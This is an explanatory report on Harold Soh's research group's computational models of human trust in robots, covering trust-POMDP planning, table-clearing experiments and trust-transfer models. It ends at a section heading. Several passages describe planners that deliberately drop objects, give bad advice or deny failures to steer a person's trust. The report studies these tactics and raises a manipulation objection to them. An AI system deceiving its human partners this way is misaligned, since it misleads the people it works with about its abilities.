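# Harold Soh's computational models of human trust in robots

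## Trust as a hidden state that a robot can estimate

Harold Soh is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who studies how people and robots work together. He received his doctorate from Imperial College London in 2014 for work on assistive robots that learn while in use. He is now an associate professor and directs the Collaborative, Learning, and Adaptive Robots (CLeAR) laboratory, according to his staff page, NUS Computing's *Harold SOH Soon Hong*. Students and colleagues, including Min Chen, Yaqi Xie, Bing Cai Kok and Joshua Lee, are lead authors on much of his work on trust, and the NUS roboticist David Hsu co-wrote several of the papers.

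The research starts from the problem that people working beside a robot can trust it less than its real abilities warrant (under-trust) or more than they warrant (over-trust). Someone who doubts a capable robot may interrupt it so often that it is of little use, while someone who trusts a poor one too much may not step in when it does its job badly.

Under-trust and over-trust can both be dangerous. NUS Computing's *Humans, Robots, and the Trust that binds them* (2020), a university feature on Soh's research, opens with the wreck of seven American destroyers at Honda Point, California, in which 23 sailors died. The officer in charge of navigation distrusted the new technique of radio direction finding and steered by dead reckoning. The best-known demonstration of over-trust is an experiment that Paul Robinette and colleagues published in 2016. In a staged fire emergency, participants followed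 a guide robot away from the marked exit, even when the same robot had navigated badly a few minutes earlier. It is unclear how much this behaviour reflected trust, since people who have agreed to take part in an experiment may simply go where the equipment leads them. But in a real fire, following the robot would have been just as dangerous whatever the reason.

Soh's public position is that a robot should aim for the right amount of trust, which is often less than the most it could get. In the 2020 feature he said that "well-calibrated trust leads to a beneficial long-term collaboration", meaning trust that matches what the robot can and will do. He said robots should also learn when to trust people, though the models in this report deal mainly with people's trust in robots. In a later podcast interview, Discovering Academia's *Harold Soh*, he gave the example of drivers who fall asleep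 in cars that still need supervision. Accidents follow, the public decides that the machines are unreliable, and trust "takes a massive hit". On this account, over-trust is one cause of under-trust, so manufacturers also have a reason to care about over-trust.

Calibrating trust sometimes means lowering it, which a robot could do by deliberately failing at a harmless task. Soh told NUS Computing that such failures "can have costs and be viewed as deceptive" and need careful thought before anyone uses them. On other topics, he said in January in NUS Computing's *A table that cleans itself* (2026) that cleaning a food court takes physical dexterity and the social sense to know when to move or stop, and that today's robots struggle with both. In May, he said in NUS Computing's *Robots at Singapore’s AI Zone to Clean, Patrol and Deliver Goods* (2026) that Singapore's institutions, technical talent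 and experience of deploying technology give the city an edge in robotics.

### What "trust" means in this work

Researchers have no agreed definition of trust. They have treated it as a belief, an attitude, an emotional response, a willingness, and the act of relying. In their 2020 review of the field, Kok and Soh wanted a definition that a robot's planning software could use. They hold that the question of trust arises only when there is uncertainty and something is at stake. They then define one agent's trust in another as a "multidimensional latent variable" that "mediates the relationship" between past events and the first agent's later choice to rely on the second in an uncertain environment.

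"Latent" means that an observer can't see the quantity directly and has to infer it from what is visible. "Mediates" means that past events affect the person's choice through trust. For example, if the person sees the robot drop a cup, their trust falls, which makes them more likely to take over next time. This is convenient for engineers because, if trust captures everything in the shared history that matters for the next decision, the robot can keep a running estimate of trust and discard the history. But that is a strong assumption, since a person who has watched a robot for an hour may take over out of boredom, or because they have become better at the task themselves, without any change in trust. Kok and Soh acknowledge that modellers often assume the causal structure of such models without testing it.

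The definition separates trust from reliance and trustworthiness, which everyday speech runs together. Reliance is the observable choice to let the robot act instead of intervening. Trustworthiness is what the robot can actually do, including any guarantees of performance or safety. Soh made the same distinction in his interview with Discovering Academia, where he described trust as our willingness to put ourselves at risk with respect to a robot's actions. That description is closer to an attitude than to a variable in a program, but it also places trust in the person, so it may not match what the robot can do.

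Some people are more disposed than others to trust any robot, even before they meet it. NUS Computing reported that in one of the laboratory's studies, with a little over 30 participants, people who were familiar with robots or played video games started out with more trust, while gender and computer use made no difference. In a model of this kind, disposition sets the starting value of trust, and experience with the particular robot then changes it.

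Some sociologists would object to using the word "trust" for robots at all. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) argues that social robotics mostly models trust in robots on trust between people, and that the analogy fails because robots cannot reproduce the conditions that make interpersonal trust possible. It adds that the field almost entirely neglects trust in institutions, although institutions design, build and deploy the robots. Kok and Soh's definition avoids part of this criticism because it requires only that some inner quantity link experience to reliance, whether or not that quantity resembles trust in a friend. The point about institutions is harder to answer. A person who distrusts the manufacturer may refuse to rely on a robot that has never failed, and a model that learns only from the robot's successes and failures cannot represent that distrust except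 in its starting value for trust.

### Measuring it

The oldest way to measure trust in a machine is to ask people about it. Around 1990 the psychologist Bonnie Muir, who studied operators of industrial automation, based a questionnaire on theories of trust between people. Operators rated how predictable the machine was, how far they could depend on it, how much faith they had that it would cope in future, and how much they trusted it overall. Studies of people and robots, including Soh's, often collect such answers on a seven-point scale. Researchers can instead observe how often people take over from the robot, how soon, and at what point in the task. Other researchers have tried economic games and physiological measures such as eye-tracking, skin response and brain activity. The physiological measures can interrupt the work less than repeated questionnaires.

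Trust ratings and behaviour can disagree, and neither is simply the correct measure of trust. A supervisor may rate their trust in a robot at six out of seven and still stop it from lifting a wine glass, because the loss would be large even if a failure is unlikely. Another may rate their trust at two but leave the robot running, because they are busy or think they would do worse themselves. John Lee and Neville Moray found in 1994 that operators' choice between automatic and manual control depended on their trust in the machine relative to their confidence in their own ability. Takeovers can therefore reflect stakes, workload and self-confidence as well as trust, so a robot that treats every takeover as distrust will often be wrong.

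Ratings are also hard to compare, because two people who trust a robot equally may give it different scores. The same person may also mean something different by "trust" after an hour with the robot, so a change in score may not reflect a change in trust. Psychologists call a scale's consistency of meaning across people and over time measurement invariance, and Kok and Soh found it mentioned only once in the literature on trust scales that they reviewed. They ask for the same scrutiny of physiological measures, whose reliability few studies report. The models in this report learn from ratings and takeovers, so these weaknesses affect them too.

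### Earlier models

Designers can give a robot fixed rules for responding to mistrust, such as prompting a user who has left an automated system unattended for too long, or apologising after an error. Kok and Soh object that such rules may not scale to robots that work in many different settings. The alternative is to model how trust changes, which researchers had been doing for decades before Soh's group began.

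Lee and Moray published an influential early model in 1992. Their participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, with pumps that they could control by hand or leave to the automation, and rated their trust as faults came and went. In simplified form, the model is

T(t) = φ·T(t−1) + a₁·P(t) + a₂·P(t−1) + b₁·F(t) + b₂·F(t−1) + noise

where T is trust, P is the performance of the system, F is the size of any fault, and t counts the trials. The first term gives trust its inertia. Because today's trust contains a fraction φ of yesterday's, a fault goes on depressing trust after the fault itself has gone, and recovery is gradual. This is a rule for trust dynamics, meaning how trust changes after a person sees the machine succeed or fail. It runs in one direction, however, from known events to a predicted rating. It gives a machine no way to work backwards from an operator's behaviour to the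 operator's trust.

In 2015, Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek introduced OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model. They applied it to a person supervising a flying robot that follows boundaries on the ground. The person can take over the steering at any time. OPTIMo represents trust as a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the new value has a bell-shaped distribution centred on the old value plus two adjustments, one for how well the robot is performing and one for whether its performance has just improved or worsened. The model also links trust to what the robot can observe. Low trust makes the person more likely to intervene, and the person occasionally reports whether their trust has gone up or down. OPTIMo combines these two parts using Bayes' rule. If the robot has been performing well but the supervisor takes over, the estimate falls by an amount that depends on how readily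 that supervisor usually intervenes.

OPTIMo produces a probability distribution over trust and updates it in real time, so the robot also has a measure of how uncertain its estimate is. Kok and Soh regard OPTIMo as the start of a major line of work that includes their own group's models. But OPTIMo uses a single number to represent trust across every task the robot might attempt, and an estimate of trust does not by itself determine what the robot should do.

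### Choosing actions when part of the state is hidden

To choose the robot's actions, Soh and his colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an established framework for making decisions over time when part of the situation is hidden. The *state* is everything about the present that matters for what happens next; here it would include which objects are still on the table and how much the person trusts the robot. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as reaching for a bottle. An *observation* is what it sees afterwards, such as whether the person stopped it. The *reward* is a number that scores outcomes, positive for a cleared object and negative for a broken one. Since the robot cannot see the whole state, it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state.

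Suppose that trust is either high or low and the robot starts with a belief of 50% in each. It reaches for a moderately fragile object. Suppose also that a trusting person would let it continue 90% of the time, and a distrustful one 40% of the time. (The figures are invented.) If the person does nothing, the belief in high trust rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20), or about 69%. If the person intervenes, it falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), about 14%. In general, after action *a* and observation *o*, the new belief in a state s′ is

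b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, which includes trust, and the factor O weights that probability by how likely the robot's observation is in that state.

A solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief so as to maximise the expected total reward over the whole task. Because the policy maximises total reward and not just the next reward, the robot may pick up an easy object to find out how the person reacts, or to build trust before attempting a hard one. Nobody has to program either tactic. Finding the policy takes a lot of computation because the planner has to consider every belief the robot might reach, so practical systems use approximate solutions and small models of the person.

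The group's models differ in what they include in the hidden part of the state. In 2018, Chen, Soh and colleagues modeled trust as a single number that rises and falls with the robot's successes and failures. Soh, Xie and colleagues then modeled it as a function of the task, so that watching a robot do one task changes a person's trust in it more for similar tasks than for dissimilar ones. In work from 2019 and 2020, Xie, Lee, Soh and others modeled the beliefs underlying trust, including what the person thinks the robot can do and what they think it is trying to achieve.

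### Where the laboratory has gone since

Trust has become less prominent in the group's output. CLeAR Lab's publication list, which is incomplete, has no title containing "trust" after 2020. The group continued to model people, including in a 2022 system for assistive communication and a 2023 paper that used large language models to predict human behaviour. Much of its other work concerns touch, grasping, safe planning and generative models. However, the lab's description of itself, *About CLeAR*, includes "better human trust models" among the things it is developing.

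The recent papers are mostly about making machines reliable. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Their method scores each input by dividing how typical it is of the cases the classifier gets right by how typical it is of the cases the classifier gets wrong. The classifier answers only when this ratio is above a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, guarantees that no other rule lets through fewer errors while rejecting the same share of correct answers. The true ratio is unknown, so they approximate it, for example from an input's distance to training examples that the classifier got right and wrong. Their methods beat earlier ones on image and language tests, including tests where the inputs look different from the training data, as paintings of cats differ from photographs. The work bears on trustworthiness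 in the sense given above, but it had no human subjects, and they do not present it as a model of anyone's trust.

The same goes for the laboratory's 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (Yu, 2026), which deals with generative models that have to satisfy several constraints at once. Pushing such a model towards all of them can make it produce outputs unlike any real data, and the method detects and corrects that drift as it happens. CLeAR Lab reports tests on image editing, robot planning and robot manipulation.

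## Trust as a single number in the robot's planning

In 2018 Min Chen, Harold Soh and colleagues introduced the trust-POMDP, which puts a single-number estimate of trust, like OPTIMo's, inside a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its planner considers how each action affects both the person's trust and the task. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020), Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues extended the model to robots that fail.

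The problem they wanted to solve had come up in one of their studies, where a person and a robot arm cleared a table together. The arm could handle every object on the table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from lifting a wine glass because they feared the glass would fall and break.

### The table-clearing task

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or intervenes and takes the object away. The robot and the person score points as a team.

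| Outcome | Each bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clears the object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops the object | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dropped bottle does no harm, a dropped can spills its contents, and a dropped glass breaks. The robot is there to save the person effort, so it scores nothing for an object if the person intervenes. A robot that never fails can earn 8 points if the person never intervenes.

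### How trust rises and falls

To learn how trust changes, Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, watched the outcome, and then answered Muir's four questions about trust on a seven-point scale. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it failed often. The trust dynamics have the form

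θ(t+1) ~ Normal(αₑ·θ(t) + βₑ, σₑ²)

where θ is trust, from 1 to 7, and e is what has just happened: which object the robot reached for, and whether it succeeded, failed or was stopped. Each outcome has its own α, β and σ. The model treats the questionnaire score as θ plus noise.

With α below 1, the same event changes trust by different amounts depending on its starting level. In an invented example where α is 0.6 and β is 0.8 after a failure, trust falls from 6 to 4.4, but only from 3 to 2.6. Likewise, in the fitted model, successes raised trust most when it was low, and failures lowered it most when it was high. Interventions left it level or slightly lower. Any scale with a top and a bottom would produce some of this pattern, since a person who has already answered 7 can only stay there or go down.

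### From trust to intervention

The second part of the model predicts what the person will do. Trust first determines b, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with the object it is reaching for:

b = S(γ·θ + η)

Here S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability, and γ and η take different values for each object. The chance that the person lets the robot continue is then

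P = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

For the glass, the probability that a person lets the robot continue is S(3b − 9(1 − b)), where b is the chance of success the person gives the robot. This probability is 0.14 when b is 0.6 and 0.86 when b is 0.9. For the can, it is 0.40 and 0.80. For a bottle, it is S(b), which is 0.65 at b = 0.6. The robot can therefore use bottles to demonstrate its ability to someone who doubts it. If it waits to reach for the glass until b has risen from 0.6 to 0.9, the expected score from the glass rises from about 0.4 to about 2.6 points.

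Under the formula, a person who is certain the robot will succeed would still take a bottle away 27% of the time, but the glass only 5% of the time, because the formula treats people as nearly indifferent when the stakes are small. Real people who are that certain probably do not behave this way.

The evidence that trust improves the predictions is also weak. Chen and colleagues compared this model with one in which b is constant for each object. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without. The trust-based model has at least three more free parameters, and the Akaike information criterion, a common rule of thumb, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each. The gain of 3.03 therefore only roughly offsets the penalty for the extra parameters. The group had published the same two figures in 2018, when it had usable data from only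 76 people, so the figures probably describe that smaller set. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both models to large differences between participants.

### The two experiments

An algorithm called SARSOP uses the two learned parts to compute the robot's policy in advance for every belief it might hold about the person's trust. This is feasible for up to about nine objects. With more, the robot would need a planner that searches only from its current belief. In the published sample run, the robot takes the three bottles first, then the can, and finally the glass.

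Chen and colleagues tested this planner against a "myopic" one that left trust out of the model. The myopic robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The robot always succeeded, but participants did not know that it would. It did not receive their questionnaire answers.

Online, 101 people worked with the trust-POMDP and 100 with the myopic planner. The trust-POMDP teams scored 0.4 standard deviations higher (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006), and people in them intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. In the laboratory, with a real arm and ten people in each group, the difference in scores was 1.5 standard deviations (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). Nobody in the trust-POMDP group intervened on the can, and the group intervened 71% less often on the glass than the myopic group did. The researchers attribute the smaller online effect to inattentive participants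 and the use of video. But with only ten people per group, the laboratory estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a difference of about 0.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

These results establish that the order of the objects matters, but they are much weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate trust. In the myopic planner's model, the chance of an intervention does not depend on the order, so the order affects the expected total only through a 1% discount on each later step. That discount was enough to make the planner move the glass first, which is about the worst time to move it with a partner who doubts the robot. Chen and colleagues did not test a robot that always takes the least risky object first, and such a robot would have followed the same sequence as the trust-POMDP in the sample run. An estimate of trust should help more where people's initial trust varies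 widely, because the robot could then go straight for the glass with someone who already trusts it.

Average trust rose in both groups and, surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between them, even though the trust-POMDP robot had completed more of its attempts. They attribute this to a primacy effect, in which early successes count for more than later ones. People who let the myopic robot take the glass at the start came to trust it much more, which offset the effect of other people's interventions. This is less of a problem for the planner than it seems, because the planner needs trust to be high when the robot reaches for the glass, which the myopic robot did at the first step and the trust-POMDP robot at the fifth. But the result does suggest that the trust-POMDP robot did not build trust any faster, and instead waited for trust to grow before reaching for the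 glass.

The fitted trust dynamics did not include a primacy effect, so the group refitted the model to the laboratory data with separate parameters for the first two steps and the last three. In a sample run with the new model, the robot moves the can second instead of fourth, because an early success raises trust more than a late one.

### Failing on purpose

If the robot is bad at handling the glass, the team does better when the person steps in. Chen and colleagues set the chance of dropping the glass at 90%, so letting the robot try has an expected score of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, compared with 0 if the person intervenes. The new policy starts with the glass because people trust the robot least at the beginning and are most likely to stop it then.

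The group next allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new policy, the robot starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person intervenes, the robot infers that trust is already low and soon goes for the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that trust is high, deliberately fails with the bottles, and reaches for the glass last, when the person will probably stop it.

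With the smaller bottle reward, the robot loses at most 0.9 points by dropping three bottles. It recovers that loss if the drops reduce its chance of being left alone with the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward, the drops would have had to reduce that chance by 38 percentage points.

The group compared this policy with one that maximises trust. The trust-maximising robot starts with the glass, partly because the person may step in and never see it fail, and partly because a failure lowers trust less before trust has grown. In an earlier draft by Chen and colleagues, the trust-maximising policy averaged −1.65 points and the trust-POMDP −1.36, over 10,000 simulated runs of each. The journal version gives −1.67 and −1.33, and describes the difference, a tenth of a standard deviation, as small.

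The comparison used only simulated partners, which followed the same equations as the planner. Within its own model, a planner that maximises the score should beat one that maximises something else. The simulation does show that more trust can mean a worse result, but it did not test whether real people would respond to dropped bottles by guarding the glass.

### The manipulation objection

A robot that drops bottles on purpose to change what its partner does appears to be manipulating that person, and Soh has said that people may see such failures as deceptive. Chen and colleagues give two practical reasons for the tactic. Their robot arm cannot speak, so it cannot warn anyone about the glass. Warnings may also fail once trust has built up. Tesla, for example, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers may ignore this after the autopilot has performed well for thousands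 of miles.

Neither reason fully answers the objection. The first applies only to this particular arm, and adding a light or a recorded message would remove it. The second is stronger, but it supports demonstrating a real weakness, and the robot has no such weakness with the bottles. The robot misleads the person about its ability with the bottles so that they will judge its ability with the glass correctly. The trust-POMDP cannot represent this difference because it uses a single number for trust in the robot across all tasks. The tactic also depends on people believing that the failures are genuine. The authors assume that people will not expect a robot to deceive them on purpose, which is reasonable only before the robot starts deceiving them. The group later tried gestures in place of actual failures.

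Whether a robot's planner will manipulate trust depends on what people do when they distrust the robot. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. The partner follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. Otherwise, they rely on their own judgement in the "disuse" version and do the opposite of the advice in the "reverse psychology" version.

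When a reverse-psychology partner's trust was below about one half, the robot's best policy was to give bad advice. The partner would probably do the opposite, which was right, and then trust the robot less after seeing that the advice was wrong. This made the partner more likely to do the opposite at the next site too. With a disuse partner, the robot advised honestly because its sensors were better than the partner's information, so it benefited when the partner believed it. When Guo and colleagues had the planner treat the partner's information as more accurate, low trust became more valuable than high trust.

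Chen's clumsy robot is in a similar position because the person handles the glass better than it does. A planner that optimizes only task performance has an incentive to lower trust whenever less trust would improve the result, even if people are not contrary.

Guo and colleagues corrected the bad advice by giving the robot a bonus for actions that gain trust. The bonus shrinks as the mission goes on. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely lowered the average score. When trust started at 0.33, with an accurate robot and reverse-psychology partners, the average score fell from −768 to −833. The bonus would work poorly in Chen's table task, because it would reward the robot for being trusted with a glass that it is going to drop.

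### Later planners and tests with people

The two-part design, with one model of how trust changes and another of how it affects behaviour, has spread to other tasks. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), for example, uses it for a robot whose supervisor may take over during a task. Fewer papers test the resulting policies on people.

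One such test replaces deliberate failure with a request for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects, some behind obstacles, from grocery shelves. The team scored 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help, 0 when the supervisor interrupted and −4 when it failed. Their model treats trust as either high or low. Under the computed policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with hard ones unless the probability that trust is high exceeds 0.73.

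Eighteen people worked with both this policy and one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it (p = 0.0007), and people also reported more trust in the robot after the trust-aware policy (p = 0.034). The comparison policy was again chosen by a small margin, since the researchers estimated that trying a hard object alone was worth 1.02 points on average and asking for help was worth 1. They did not test a policy that asks for help with every hard object, which would score about 76 on those estimates. The trust-aware median is higher than that, which is some evidence that estimating trust helped, though a direct comparison would be much better evidence.

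The model fitted by Mangalindan and colleagues also casts doubt on starting with the bottles. In that model, a success with an easy object never moved a supervisor from low trust to high, whereas a success with a hard one did so with probability 0.64 (standard error 0.27). In Chen's experiment, successes with bottles did raise trust. A model with only two trust levels cannot show small gains, which may explain part of the conflict. Most of the supervisors also started with high trust, so low trust in that study probably followed a failure, while Chen's participants had not yet seen the robot do anything. Easy successes may therefore raise trust in people new to the robot but have little effect on those who have just seen it crash into a shelf.

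For delivery robots, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a similar model to human data and included what the robot says after a failure. A long explanation was the best way to restore low trust, and denying the failure was the best way to avoid losing trust. The planned next step was to compute a policy from the model and test it on people. If that policy's goal includes keeping trust high, the planner will tend to choose denial, and the manipulation objection will apply even more clearly.

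The most direct evidence on how people react to a machine that steers their beliefs comes from a driving simulator study, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026). An automated car tried to merge into each of 30 participants' lanes 20 times under each of three controllers. The first yielded predictably, and drivers increasingly refused to let it in. The second kept drivers unsure whether it would yield, so that they gave way. The third switched between the two according to how often its recent merges had succeeded and whether the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

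The switching controller got drivers to give way about as well as the unpredictable one. Median trust, on a seven-point scale, was 5 for the yielding car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one. Drivers and car were competing for the same stretch of road, so the result may not carry over to clearing a table, where both partners want the same outcome. But Mun and colleagues measured a loss of trust caused by how the car influenced people, and the trust-POMDP has no term for that. In that model, trust changes only in response to successes, failures and interventions, so a planner that uses it would predict that a staged failure would lower trust no more than a real one.

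## Trust as a function of the task

The trust-POMDP used a single number for trust, so a success with a bottle also raised the predicted confidence in the robot for the can and the glass. A single number may be good enough for five objects on one table, but it is less plausible for a robot that also navigates a house, because a person who sees it lift a bottle learns little about whether it can follow someone across a crowded room.

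In *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks* (2018), Soh, Shu and colleagues measured how much a person's trust in a robot at one task changes after the person watches it do another. They call this trust transfer, and they built two models of it. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2020), the longer journal version, adds a third model and further analysis. The data are public.

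### The experiment

The group recruited 32 people, with an average age of 24, on a university campus and ran the same experiment in two settings. In one, a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, worked in a laboratory laid out like a studio apartment. Its twelve tasks were to pick up and place six objects, such as a can of chips or a lemon, and to navigate indoors in six ways, such as going to the table or following a person. In the other, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a simulated self-driving car that parked, merged and crossed junctions.

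Each participant first sorted the twelve tasks into four groups of three, by category and by difficulty. They then rated their trust that the robot could do three of the tasks, on a scale from 1 to 7. Next they watched it attempt two tasks from one group, and saw either two successes or two failures. Finally they rated the observed tasks and the original three again. Of the original three, one matched the observed tasks in category and difficulty, one only in category, and one only in difficulty.

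The failures were mild. The arm missed the object, the robot drove to the wrong place, or the car stopped short of the parking space or left the road and halted. The researchers avoided catastrophic failures because they might have destroyed trust in the robot.

In the household setting, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the observed ones by 0.28 points on average if the tasks shared a category, and by 1.78 points if they did not. In both settings, ratings also changed more within a category than across categories. They still changed across categories, so watching the robot handle a bottle had some effect on trust in its navigation. The sorting exercise may have exaggerated the pattern, since people who have just grouped tasks may feel they should rate each group consistently.

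The effect of difficulty is harder to establish. People who saw the robot succeed at a hard task trusted it with easier ones, while those who saw it succeed at an easy task were more doubtful about harder ones. In the driving setting, the gap between the observed and the unseen task was 1.25 points when the unseen task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder. Soh and colleagues report the same direction for household tasks, but the two averages they print contradict the accompanying sentence and have probably been swapped. *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019), a short summary of the work, gives only the direction of the effect.

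Each of these averages comes from about eight people. The driving averages and their standard errors imply a p-value of about 0.03, much weaker evidence than the reported value of below 0.001. The measure is also a problem because it is the gap between two ratings after the demonstration, not the change in the second rating. If people trust the robot less with hard tasks to begin with, the gap will be wide after an easy success even if that success raised both ratings equally.

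The group expected that after a robot failed at a task, distrust would spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones. The data showed a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. At least one participant reasoned this way, arguing that a robot that could not get around something stationary would not be able to follow something moving.

If the difficulty effect is real, it casts doubt on the trust-POMDP's tactic of starting with the bottles. It would also fit the later grocery-shelf study by Mangalindan and colleagues. In their fitted model, easy successes never turned low trust into high trust.

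Participants also answered Muir's general questions about trust in the robot. Their general score correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks like the ones they had just watched, at 0.66 to 0.80 with their trust in tasks of a different difficulty, and at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks in a different category. Judging by the squared correlations, the general score accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variation in trust for similar tasks, but only a quarter to about a third for tasks in a different category. People asked about the robot in general seem to have answered largely about what they had just seen it do. This affects the trust-POMDP too, because its designers fitted it to answers to the same questions.

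In the journal analysis, Soh and colleagues also found that experience with robots was associated with higher initial trust, but only at the 10% significance level. Video gaming experience was associated with how much trust changed, and its association with initial trust was, if anything, negative. The university's feature on Soh's work incorrectly reports that both kinds of experience were associated with higher initial trust.

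### Three models

All three models represent trust as a function, written τ(x), that takes a description x of any task and returns a number between 0 and 1. Each time the person sees the robot succeed or fail at a task, the whole function changes.

The group described each task in words, such as "pick and place a glass cup". They replaced each word with a word vector, a standard list of 50 numbers that is similar for words used in similar contexts, and averaged the vectors. Each model then learns to compress this average into a point in a smaller space, where tasks that people treat alike should lie close together. The group did not give the models the tasks' difficulty or categories, but the hybrid model still placed tasks of the same category and difficulty near each other.

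**The Gaussian process model** assumes that people learn about a robot by Bayes' rule. The person is unsure of a hidden score f(x) for each task, and the higher the score, the likelier the robot is to succeed. A Gaussian process describes that uncertainty with a mean and a variance for every task, plus a measure of how strongly the scores of any two tasks go together. That measure, the kernel, is

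k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)

where d is the distance between the two tasks in the learned space. It equals 1 for identical tasks and approaches 0 for very different ones.

Suppose that every score starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the noise in the robot's performance also has a variance of 1. Trust in every task is then 0.50. The robot now succeeds at one task. For a task whose similarity to it is s, the update gives

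- new mean = s/√π, or about 0.564·s
- new variance = 1 − s²/π, or about 1 − 0.318·s²
- trust = Φ(new mean / √(1 + new variance))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A failure has the opposite effect.

| Similarity to the observed task | New mean after a success | New variance | Trust after a success | Trust after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
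| 1 (the same task) | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

On the seven-point scale, one success raises trust in the observed task from 4 to 5 and trust in the dissimilar task from 4 to about 4.1. A second success at the same task raises trust less, from 0.67 to 0.75, because the person is already more certain. The exact result of Bayes' rule is not a Gaussian process, so the model replaces it with the closest Gaussian process after each observation.

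The kernel is symmetric, so the similarity between an easy task and a hard one is the same in both directions. To reproduce the effect of difficulty, the model has to start with different expectations for different tasks. The version that worked best does this with pseudo-observations, which are invented good and bad experiences that the model treats as part of the person's past. The model learns them from the training data, so they represent an average person's first impressions. Trust in a task close to a bad pseudo-observation starts low and takes more successes to raise.

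**The neural model** does not assume Bayes' rule. It keeps a list of numbers θ as a memory of what the robot has done, and represents each task by another list z. Trust is

τ = S(θ·z)

where S is the logistic function from the previous section and θ·z is the inner product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. In an invented example with two entries, let θ be (0.5, 0.1). A grasping task at (2, 0) gets S(1.0), or 0.73, and a navigation task at (0, 2) gets S(0.2), or 0.55. After each observation a recurrent network, a kind of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, works out a new θ from the old one, the task and the outcome. It learns from the data how much to keep and how much to overwrite.

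**The hybrid model** adds a small neural network to the Gaussian process model. At each step, it applies the Bayesian update to the means and then adds a correction from the network, which learns any regular pattern the update leaves unexplained.

### How well the models predict

Soh and colleagues tested the models on people left out of training, three at a time, and separately on tasks left out of training, one at a time. For comparison, they included two simpler models, a linear Gaussian model that updates one number for all tasks, much as OPTIMo does, and a constant model that never changes its estimate. Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and reported trust, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

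| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Gaussian process with pseudo-observations | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Gaussian process without prior bias | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Linear Gaussian | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
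| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

An error of 0.16 is about one point on a seven-point scale, so if a person answers 5, the hybrid model will typically have predicted about 4 or 6. Part of this error is unavoidable for models of this kind because they give the same prediction for any two people who have seen the same events. Before the first demonstration, they give the same prediction for everyone.

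The hybrid beats the linear Gaussian model by 0.14 to 0.35 of a point. About half to three-quarters of the improvement over constant trust comes from letting a single number rise and fall. For new people, each figure has a standard error of about 0.01, and the hybrid's advantage over the linear Gaussian model is roughly two to four times that.

The group concluded that accounting for trust transfer improves predictions, but the table supports a narrower claim. The Gaussian process without prior bias already includes transfer between similar tasks, yet for new people in the driving setting it does no better than the linear Gaussian model. The improvement there comes from adding the pseudo-observations, which describe what people expect of each task before they have seen anything. A single-number model with a separate starting level for each task would have been a fairer comparison, and it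 might have closed much of the gap. Transfer seems to help more with new tasks, where the plain Gaussian process beats the linear model in both settings. But the new tasks were closely related to the old ones. For example, a model that has to predict trust with a lemon has already learned from an apple.

### Whether people update as Bayesians

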